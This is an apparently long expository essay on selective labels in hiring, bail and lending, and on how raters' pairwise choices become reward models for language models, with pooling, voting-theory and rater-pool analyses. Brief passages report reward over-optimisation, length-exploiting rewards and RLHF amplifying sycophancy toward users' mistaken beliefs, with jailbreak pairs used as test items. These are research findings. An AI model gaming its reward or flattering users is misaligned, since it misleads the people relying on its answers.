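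The researchers trained two models on people whom the firm had interviewed before 2018, then had each choose among later applicants. An ordinary supervised model picked those with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty term is larger for an applicant whose file differs from those in the training data, such as someone with a rare degree. Two applicants with the same predicted chance therefore get different scores if the training data include many people like one and few like the other. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the new results to the training data and retrained both models.

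| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The exploring model was not instructed to favour any group, but it gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them and partly because their education and work histories were less common in the data. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than their share of the recruiters' selections.

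The 10% in the table comes from a count, but the other two hiring rates are estimates because the firm never interviewed most of the people the models chose. Li, Raymond and Bergman handled the missing outcomes in three ways.

The simplest approach was to look only at applicants whom the firm had interviewed. The researchers built a model to imitate the recruiters' choices and compared its rankings with those of the supervised model. Where the two disagreed, the firm had hired 17–20% of the applicants the supervised model ranked higher and 5–8% of those the imitation model ranked higher. This comparison uses only real outcomes, but it could be unfair to the recruiters, because their main skill might be rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview.

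To cover everyone the models chose, the researchers reweighted the interviewed applicants. If recruiters interviewed one in ten people with a certain kind of file and the model would have selected them all, each interviewed person counts ten times. This produced the 32% and 27%. The method assumes that recruiters did not spot anything in the applications that predicts hiring but is missing from the data. This is more plausible here than in most settings, since the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond what the researchers had. The method also requires that recruiters had some chance of interviewing every kind of applicant the models chose, and the estimated chances were all above zero.

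The third method tested that assumption. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more generous than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, applicants passed by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those passed by lenient ones, but they did no better. The researchers then looked at applicants who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter had their file. Among these, the firm more often hired people whom either model had scored highly. High scorers from the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers from the supervised model were less likely to be.

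All three methods give fairly strong evidence that the models' choices led to higher hiring rates than the recruiters' did. The evidence about learning is weaker, because the researchers had results only for applicants the firm had interviewed. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed five, the researchers could add only those five results. The model therefore stayed uncertain for longer than it would have in real use, and kept giving large bonuses to similar people. To see what more complete feedback might do, the researchers simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants. The exploring model detected the change sooner than the supervised one, which rarely selected the applicants whose results would have revealed it. When the researchers simulated a fall in quality among minority applicants, the exploring model sharply reduced the number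 it selected.

The label "hired" also reflects a manager's decision, combined with the applicant's decision to accept. Li, Raymond and Bergman acknowledge that managers may be biased and say they test whether a model can improve the firm's choices by the firm's own standard. They had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. Higher model scores were associated with somewhat better ratings and more promotions, but not consistently, and the sample is small and far from random.

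The supervised model learned from outcomes among people the firm had selected, a setting where bias reversal can occur, yet it chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. This doesn't contradict Rambachan and Roth, because their result depends on the decision-maker having useful private knowledge, and the third method showed no sign that the recruiters had any. If they had none, a higher bar for a group would have reduced the number of examples from that group without making the people interviewed better than expected from their files.

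### Lenient and strict judges

Judges in a bail hearing see the defendant and hear the lawyers, so they have information that the case records lack. Researchers can work around this problem where courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 70. Their defendants are alike on average, so the lenient judge's cases show how some of the defendants the strict judge would have jailed behave after release.

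A researcher can have a model pick the 20 riskiest defendants to jail from the 90 the lenient judge released. That leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released, all with known outcomes. If 5 of those 70 missed court, compared with 8 of the strict judge's 70, the model chose better at the same level of strictness. The comparison doesn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved, but it works only for rules stricter than the lenient judge, because it gives no information about the ten defendants that judge detained.

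*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this approach on New York City cases and concluded that a model could rank defendants by risk better than judges did. In one simulation, the model's choices would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mostly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. These totals depend partly on estimates of how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they are less certain than the comparison between judges.

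A better ranking can still be unfair. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found that a bail algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same underlying potential for pretrial misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the overall racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations. So even if bias reversal favoured Black defendants, it was too weak to offset whatever favoured white defendants.

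To make such a comparison, researchers need to know how often each group would misbehave if judges released everyone. No judge does, but researchers can estimate these rates from differences between judges. If misconduct among released defendants rises steadily from the strictest judge to the most lenient, they can extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The further they extend it, the more the estimate depends on the trend's assumed shape. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), by the same three authors, uses the assignment of New York judges to build algorithms without this kind of discrimination. The new algorithms also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the outcomes that detention had hidden.

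### Guessing how refused borrowers would have behaved

Lenders that decide by formula cannot compare lenient and strict decision-makers. They have long used reject inference instead, which gives refused applicants estimated labels and adds them to the training data. Researchers have rarely been able to tell whether it works, because they usually test it on approved applicants rather than on a group that includes refused ones.

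Kozodoi and colleagues ran a better test with Monedo, an online lender that normally approved 20–40% of applicants but had also approved a random sample. They measured how often each model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Correct rankings in the random sample |
|---|---|
| Count them all as defaulters | 66.8% |
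| Ignore them | 79.8% |
| Give approved applicants who resemble them more weight | 80.4% |
| Add estimated labels for selected refusals | 81.7% |

The researchers' own method performed best. It labels only some of the refused applicants, because guesses about all of them add more noise than information. They estimated that it would add $2.97 of profit per loan compared with ignoring refusals, given an average loan of $375 and assuming that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. Several established methods did no better than ignoring refusals, and the researchers call the potential of reject inference modest. Treating every refusal as a default did the most harm, as one would expect, since many of the people Monedo refused would have repaid.

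Kozodoi and colleagues found that missing labels did more damage to testing than to training, so a lender may gain more from measuring its model's errors accurately than from improving the model. In a simulation, they estimated the default rate among the people a model would approve. When they tested the model only on past borrowers, the estimate was about 1%, while the true figure was about 21%, because the old scoring model had already rejected most of the people on whom the new one would make mistakes. They then included refused applicants in the test. They used the lender's existing scores as probabilities of default, drew possible outcomes from them many times, and averaged the results. This brought the estimates much closer to the true figure, and they calculated that using this method to choose how many applicants to approve would add $29.27 per loan.

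### Answers that no rater has compared

Preference labels have a similar gap, because raters compare only answers that some model has produced, while a reward model trained on those comparisons must score any answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected most comparisons on answers from models that had only learned to imitate human-written examples. Reinforcement learning then changed the model, which changed the kinds of answer the reward model had to score.

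In one respect, the problem is milder for reward models than in lending or bail. The reward model receives the same request and answer as the rater, so no unrecorded interview or court hearing affects what gets compared. The main difficulty, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, is that some kinds of case have almost no chance of appearing in the data.

In another respect, missing labels are a worse problem for a reward model than for a bank's model. The bank's model scores whoever applies, whereas reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good and all deserve a score of zero, but the reward model's scores are randomly off by about one point. The highest score will be about 3.2, and this error grows as the search covers more answers.

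The errors can also be systematic. Suppose raters saw answers of 100 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it contained more of what the user needed. A reward model might learn that every extra word adds to the score, which is a decent rule within that range. Training may then push the language model towards answers of 2,000 words, which the reward model will score highly even though raters never saw any that long.

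Reward over-optimisation occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model and training smaller reward models on its comparison labels. They then selected answers that scored highly on a smaller model, or trained a model to produce them. As this optimisation increased, the gold model's score for the answers rose and then fell.

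For the method of generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gold score followed a simple curve,

gold score = d(a − bd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's starting behaviour, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the results. For small d the gain is roughly ad. The loss grows with d², so the score peaks at d = a/2b and then declines. Reinforcement learning produced a curve of a slightly different shape, a(d) minus a term in d log d. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better gold scores. Because the standard was itself a model, the experiment shows how far a reward model can depart from the source of its labels, but not where the peak would be with human raters.

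### The price of a missing label

A developer who suspects over-optimisation can have the newly trained model answer some requests, show the answers to raters, and retrain the reward model on their choices. In the example about length, raters would see 2,000-word answers for the first time and could reject them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this at Anthropic roughly every week. Each round changes the model again, so the developer has to keep collecting raters' choices. Raters still see only what the current models write, so they cannot judge an excellent answer that no model produces, just as no bank can observe whether a reliable borrower repays if every bank refuses the loan.

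A bank can find out whether an applicant will repay a loan only by lending to them. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) defines the value of a decision as D(Y − c), where D is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and c is the cost of accepting someone. Refusing an applicant has a value of zero and produces no label, while accepting one produces a label and has a value of 1 − c if they succeed or −c if they fail. Earlier work, on which the paper builds, found that a decision-maker learning from selective labels should give everyone at least some chance of acceptance. But when that chance is small, the few people accepted must represent many others, and the model can change a great deal from one round to the next. Rateike and colleagues reduce this instability by also learning from the files of people who were refused.

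The loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed give a rough cost for labeling refused applicants by lending to them. A $375 loan at 17.33% interest earns about $65 if the borrower repays and loses about $155 if the borrower defaults and the lender recovers half of what is owed. If refused applicants are as likely to default as to repay, each label costs the lender $45 on average, or $45,000 for a thousand, and the lender must wait for the loans to fall due. Labels from mortgages would cost far more and take years. Some borrowers would also end up with debts they could not pay. An experimental interview takes only a few hours of staff time, while releasing a high-risk defendant to learn from the result could endanger a stranger.

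Preference data are not cheap in total, but a rater's time costs about the same whether the answer is excellent or terrible, and the label is available immediately. The developer can therefore have raters label the strangest answers first. A bank, by contrast, pays most for labels on the applicants it has most reason to refuse.

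## How a rater's choice becomes a reward

Raters choose between answers, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every answer the language model might write. Developers get these scores by fitting them to many thousands of raters' choices.

### One comparison

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The developer has the language model answer twice. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Answer A is two sentences of advice. Answer B gives the same advice as eight numbered steps and adds a warning about hot water. A rater reads both, checks the developer's written instructions and chooses A.

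Each training record contains the request (or the whole conversation so far), the chosen answer and the rejected one. It leaves out the instructions given to the rater. If a rater following a rule about brevity and a rater who dislikes numbered lists make the same choice between the same two answers, their records are therefore identical.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, ties each choice to a difference between two scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

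P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Inverting the function turns a probability back into a gap, so if 70 of 100 raters choose A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit this result, and so do 10.85 and 10, because only the difference matters.

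Developers usually have only one or a few labels for each pair, so they can't calculate every gap this way. They train the reward model to reduce a penalty, or loss, on each label:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. At a gap of 0.85, the 70 labels for A each push with a force of 0.3, and the 30 labels for B each push back with a force of 0.7. Both sides total 21, so the gap stops changing. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses this loss for its reward models, on preference data that it describes as noisy and often labelled by AI judges.

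### A close relative of the credit model

The mortgage model in Zou and Khern-am-nuai's study, a logistic regression, passes a weighted sum of the facts in a file through σ. A simple reward model does the same with the features f of an answer, such as its length. With w for the weights:

P(loan approved) = σ(w · facts in the file)

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (f(A) − f(B)))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences". If length were the only feature and B were 100 words longer than A, a weight of −0.0085 per word would produce the gap of 0.85. In a full-sized reward model, a language model computes the features, and training adjusts both the features and the weights.

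Training a reward model on raters' choices is similar enough to classification that ordinary classification software can do it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared Bradley–Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers by having each pick the best of 500 answers, and the classifiers generally picked better ones.

A reward model's score has no meaning on its own, unlike a credit model's probability for an applicant, which a bank can compare with a cut-off. The reward model is trained only on the difference between two answers' scores, so anything the answers share, including the request, cancels out.

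The larger difference is that a bank uses its model to sort applicants, while a developer trains another model to maximise the reward model's score. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick prefer the term "reward model" in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) because the model is a target for optimisation and may not represent human values accurately.

### Two kinds of rater, one score

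The 70% could come from 100 similar people who each waver between the answers, or from people who disagree. As a separate example of disagreement, suppose 60% of raters like short answers and choose A nine times in ten, while 40% like thorough ones and choose A two times in ten. Of every 100 choices, 54 + 8 = 62 favour A, so the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49.

If the two groups were fitted separately, the gap would be 2.20 for the raters who like short answers and −1.39 for the others. The pooled figure describes neither group, and it also differs from the average of their gaps, which would be 0.76. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say the single score belongs to a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices at once.

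Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO keeps the same reward difference implicitly and still has no account of whose preferences should count.

### How training magnifies a small lead

In the final stage, training looks for the behaviour that maximises

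average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new model might give, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, and then averages over the new model's answers. The optimisation strength β sets how little this distance costs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution, in which

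new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward).

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With the pooled gap of 0.49 and β = 5, the odds of A become e^(5 × 0.49) ≈ 11.6 to 1, so the trained model gives A 92% of the time. The 40% of people who like thorough answers get one only 8% of the time.

| Raters' choices for A | Model gives A at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 20 |
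|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| 62% | 62% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The effect resembles that of the cut-off in lending, which turned a modest difference in approval rates into a large one, but the effect here grows smoothly with β. Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only 10% of the time, the same reward would raise this to 15% at β = 1 and 56% at β = 5. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the trained model can therefore misrepresent raters' preferences even when the reward model is perfect. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's preferred answer almost disappears, "preference collapse". A 51% majority is enough to cause it if there is no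 penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the model gives answers in the proportions the reward model implies. In tests on two small language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%, though the method was designed to reduce that measure. Matching these proportions is attractive for questions of taste, but on a factual question the model would give the wrong answer 30% of the time if 30% of raters preferred it.

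Real training only approaches the ideal end point that the formula describes. A developer can also skip this training, generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the model is equally likely to generate A or B, and A has the higher score. With N = 4, the user gets A unless all four answers are B, which happens one time in 16, so the user gets A 94% of the time. Because this method uses only the order of the scores, the result is the same whether raters prefer A 51% or 99% of the time.

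### What the label leaves out

The label doesn't record how strongly the rater felt. Someone who found A slightly crisper and someone who thought B's advice would ruin the jumper both produce "A preferred". Bradley–Terry training estimates the strength of a preference from how often each answer is chosen, assuming that people choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally. That works if one person judges the same pair many times. But when many people each judge the pair once, a frequency near 50% could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups strongly disagree.

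A form with an even number of options, such as the eight-point scale that Lambert describes, makes a rater choose one answer even when both seem equally good. Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, has instead offered a "tie" button. The standard loss doesn't account for ties, so a developer has to drop them or change the loss.

The rater's reasons are also missing. A was shorter, had no list and left out the warning, and any of these could have determined the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that training uses only the verdict, not the qualities behind it or their relative importance. The reward model has to infer these from patterns across similar comparisons.

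The usual training record omits who the rater was and what instructions they had. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context. They studied its effects with public data from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested the models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" requests, which are worded to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

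| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves had no information about which standard applied to a comparison. It kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness, but ranked the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. The two standards would conflict even if every rater followed their instructions perfectly.

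### Pooling as an election

When raters disagree, fitting one score to all their choices works like holding a vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who would prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

Under this rule, the result can depend on which other answers are present. Suppose raters compare three answers about the jumper: the short one, the detailed one, and a clumsy rewording of the detailed one. Suppose 55% of the raters rank them short, detailed, reworded, and the other 45% rank them detailed, reworded, short.

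| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to detailed | Preferred to reworded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Detailed | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Reworded | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Most raters prefer the short answer to the detailed one, yet the detailed answer gets the highest reward because raters always prefer it to its clumsy copy. Without the copy, the short answer would get the highest reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey work that applies voting theory to preference data in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They consider this a hazard that arises naturally with language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer. One proposed fix gives less weight to answers that are very similar to others, but a developer must then define how similar is too similar.

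Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer the reworded answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's Borda count would fall to 45% and the short answer would rank first.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and treat the minority's labels as noise. Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. The short answer then comes first, with two wins to the detailed answer's one, so the majority vote has changed which answer the model learns to give.

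These results assume unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared internal numbers, so changing one score changes others, which can make its rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

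### When pooling costs users something

Even when raters disagree, pooled scores can rank answers by their average value to raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens, under mild conditions, if raters' departures from the average opinion follow the same random pattern for every answer. The ranking may not match these averages when people differ more about some answers than others.

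Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the users giving feedback are well off and lose one point of usefulness by reading about the grant, while 20% are poor and gain 50 points. Mentioning the grant then adds an average of 9.2 points per user (0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of the labels go against mentioning it, so the reward model learns to favour leaving it out. No algorithm can reliably correct this from the comparisons alone, because the labels would be the same if the poorer students gained only one point. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to strong preferences can also be useful, since it may be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme ones.

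Gölz and colleagues measure the worst possible loss. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a training method achieves. They assume that each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness s. At s = 1, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 73% of the time, and at s = 5, 99% of the time. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

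(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

This is 1.08 at s = 1 and 2.53 at s = 5. The worst case gets worse as choices become more reliable because a user who always picks the better answer doesn't show how much better it is.

Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can do much worse than this limit. When the model must also stay close to a starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It trains a model without using scores, aiming for answers that raters would prefer at least as often as any other model's. It can also handle cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern.

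*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model usually gives. If the two match and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT used answers from models like the one that reinforcement learning started from, so a large mismatch seems unlikely there. Lambert describes collecting comparisons on the current family of models as an important working assumption in the field. The exponential result is therefore a poor guide to ordinary practice, but the basic limit still applies because it comes from what the labels omit.

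### Keeping the differences

One response is to design the reward model so that disagreement shows in its scores. The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In their experiment with Anthropic's data, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but 53% for the two combined. A developer could see from this that something was missing, but not what it was. Judging each answer by the bottom end of its range also made the model trained on both halves more cautious. In one version, it preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of jailbreak pairs, down from 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these scores.

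*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set, weighted so that the total weight of the models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who preferred it. For the original pair of answers about the jumper, one reward model that prefers A could have a weight of 62% and another that prefers B a weight of 38%. The developer trains a language model on each, then shows users both answers, lets them choose a model, or picks one at random according to the weights. In tests, these sets matched raters' splits better than any single reward model could. The method doesn't require knowing who the raters were, but it requires several raters' choices on each pair. It can't recover the real groups, since many different mixtures of people would produce the same 62%.

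Recovering the groups requires several choices from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that separate two-way comparisons cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe results where two comparisons per rater are enough, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. They add that the time a rater takes to decide can indicate how strongly they feel. InstructGPT's rankings held some of this information, but the standard loss treats each pair in a ranking as a separate vote.

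Other methods fit rewards to individuals. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains a separate Bradley–Terry model on each user's choices, so it needs enough choices from every user to fit one. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons. With personal rewards, people who like thorough answers would get the eight steps, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn that such rewards could also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

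Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, work with groups that the developer defines in advance and can recognise from a user's settings or saved history. The groups may overlap, and each user supplies only one comparison. Their method trains a single model that varies its answers by group, and guarantees every group the worst-case limit that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice per person for training. Under Nash learning, the best single mix of coffees would have given the worst-served group about 28% more satisfaction than it received. Under the new method, the figure was about 8%. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a chatbot could give, and the method can help only if the developer has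 defined groups whose members want similar things.

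## Who the judges are and whom they stand for

A reward learned from pooled ratings can reflect only the preferences of the people who gave them, even if the model's users would prefer something else. The usual worry with preference labels is which groups the raters belong to. With loan files, the worry is usually about the applicants' groups, such as whether a bank's officers treated Black applicants worse than white ones.

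The people who made past decisions and the raters who compare model answers act for different parties. A loan officer acts for a bank, which can later compare the officer's decisions with repayments. A rater stands in for users, who never rate the answers used in training and may have little in common with the rater.

### The decision-maker's own group

Who the judge is can still matter for decision labels. A common proposal for making decisions fairer is to put more women and minorities in charge of them, on the theory that they will treat applicants from their own group better. Researchers have tested this theory several times, with mixed results.

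Brock and De Haas (2021), in *Discriminatory Lending*, had 334 employees of a Turkish bank judge real loan applications from small businesses, and randomly varied whether the applicant appeared to be a man or a woman. The employees approved both versions at about the same rate, but they were 26% more likely to require a guarantor, someone who must repay the loan if the borrower doesn't, when the applicant was a woman. Approval records alone would not show this difference. The employees' own gender had little to do with the difference. Their work experience mattered three times as much, and their score on a test of unconscious stereotypes about women in business mattered six times as much.

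In universities, adding women to the panel did not help female candidates. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, in *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, studied about 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain, where a lottery chose the members of each national committee. Among candidates with similar research records, women were about 1.5 percentage points less likely than men to qualify. An extra woman on an Italian committee of five widened this gap by between 0.4 and 3.3 points, while in Spain the effect was close to zero. Individual votes from Italy suggest that female evaluators were only slightly kinder to female candidates than their male colleagues were, and that the men became harsher on female candidates once a woman joined the committee. Li, Raymond and Bergman cite an earlier study in which women applying to become judges in Spain did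 worse before committees that included women.

Race made more difference in American mortgage lending. Frame, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders*, matched applications to individual loan officers, whose race they inferred from names and office locations. Among applications handled by white officers, those from minority borrowers were about 5 percentage points less likely to end in a loan than similar ones from white borrowers. This gap was 2 to 4 points smaller among applications handled by minority officers.

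Minority borrowers defaulted 1.7 percentage points more often than similar white borrowers when they had the same white officer, and no more often when they had a minority officer. If favouritism explained the extra loans, they should have gone to riskier borrowers, so these default rates count against it. Frame and colleagues conclude that minority officers probably had better information about minority applicants. For example, an officer who understands how a family earns its money may know which extra documents to request.

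When arrests are used as labels, a police officer's race can affect whether a label exists. *The role of officer race and gender in police-civilian interactions in Chicago* (Ba, Knox and colleagues, 2021) compared officers who had the same patrol assignment in the same month, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. Per 100 shifts, Black officers made about 15 fewer stops (29%) and 2 fewer arrests (21%) than white officers. The difference came largely from minor offences. Black officers stopped 39% fewer Black civilians than white officers did, but only 17% fewer white civilians. Arrest records therefore depend on which officers patrol a street as well as how many. The data don't show which officers' arrests came closer to the true pattern of offending.

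Together, these studies give little support to the idea that people reliably favour their own group. A judge's background seems to matter more when it brings useful knowledge, as it apparently did in mortgage lending, or affects how the judge uses discretion, as in Chicago. Frame and colleagues could tell knowledge from favouritism because borrowers later repaid or defaulted. When two groups of raters prefer different chatbot answers, usually no later event shows which group judged better.

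### Early rater pools

The first widely used preference data came from small and unusual groups. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and many were aged 25 to 34, while Anthropic's raters were mostly white. These figures describe the early research projects, and the companies' current pools may differ.

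Even if OpenAI had drawn InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors at random from its users, a group making up 5% of users would have had two members among them on average, and a 13% chance of having none. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was trying to draw a random sample. According to Lodoen and Orchard, OpenAI selected raters with high rates of agreement, and Anthropic looked for strong writers because it believed they would also be good judges. Choosing people who agree makes labels more consistent, but it also removes some of the disagreement that exists among users. If raters chosen this way agree about three-quarters of the time, that rate reflects how they were selected as well as the answers they judged.

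### PRISM: 1,500 people and their own questions

Some researchers have since designed datasets mainly around who the raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to prevent countries with many Prolific workers from dominating. The pool is much broader than earlier ones but still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

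The participants wrote their own requests. Kirk and colleagues asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidance on what makes an answer good, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to apply the company's priorities. Kirk and colleagues also linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, which most preference datasets omit. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses these profiles to study models that adapt to individual users, and notes that few other datasets are suitable for this.

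Before the conversations, participants also rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot. They largely agreed on factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Whether a chatbot should reflect their own values averaged 54, with ratings spread across most of the scale. These survey ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for preferring an answer, so a developer could reach different conclusions from the same people by asking differently.

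Raters in such a project choose the topics, so the makeup of the pool affects what they ask as well as which responses they prefer. Kirk and colleagues found that people of different ages, genders and regions raised some subjects more often than others, though people from many backgrounds contributed to every topic. The kind of conversation participants were told to start also had a significant effect on the topics they raised.

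### Community Alignment: when all the answers are alike

A diverse pool of raters can express its differences only if the answers they compare differ too. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, religious raters will have to choose among those, and their labels will look like everyone else's.

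To see how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, each with four answers. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers had edited the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced. The main analysis used two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll: traditional and religious values against secular ones, and security against self-expression.

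In all five countries the average person was close to the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same requests, and used another model to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both secular and self-expressive values as the models' lowest score on each.

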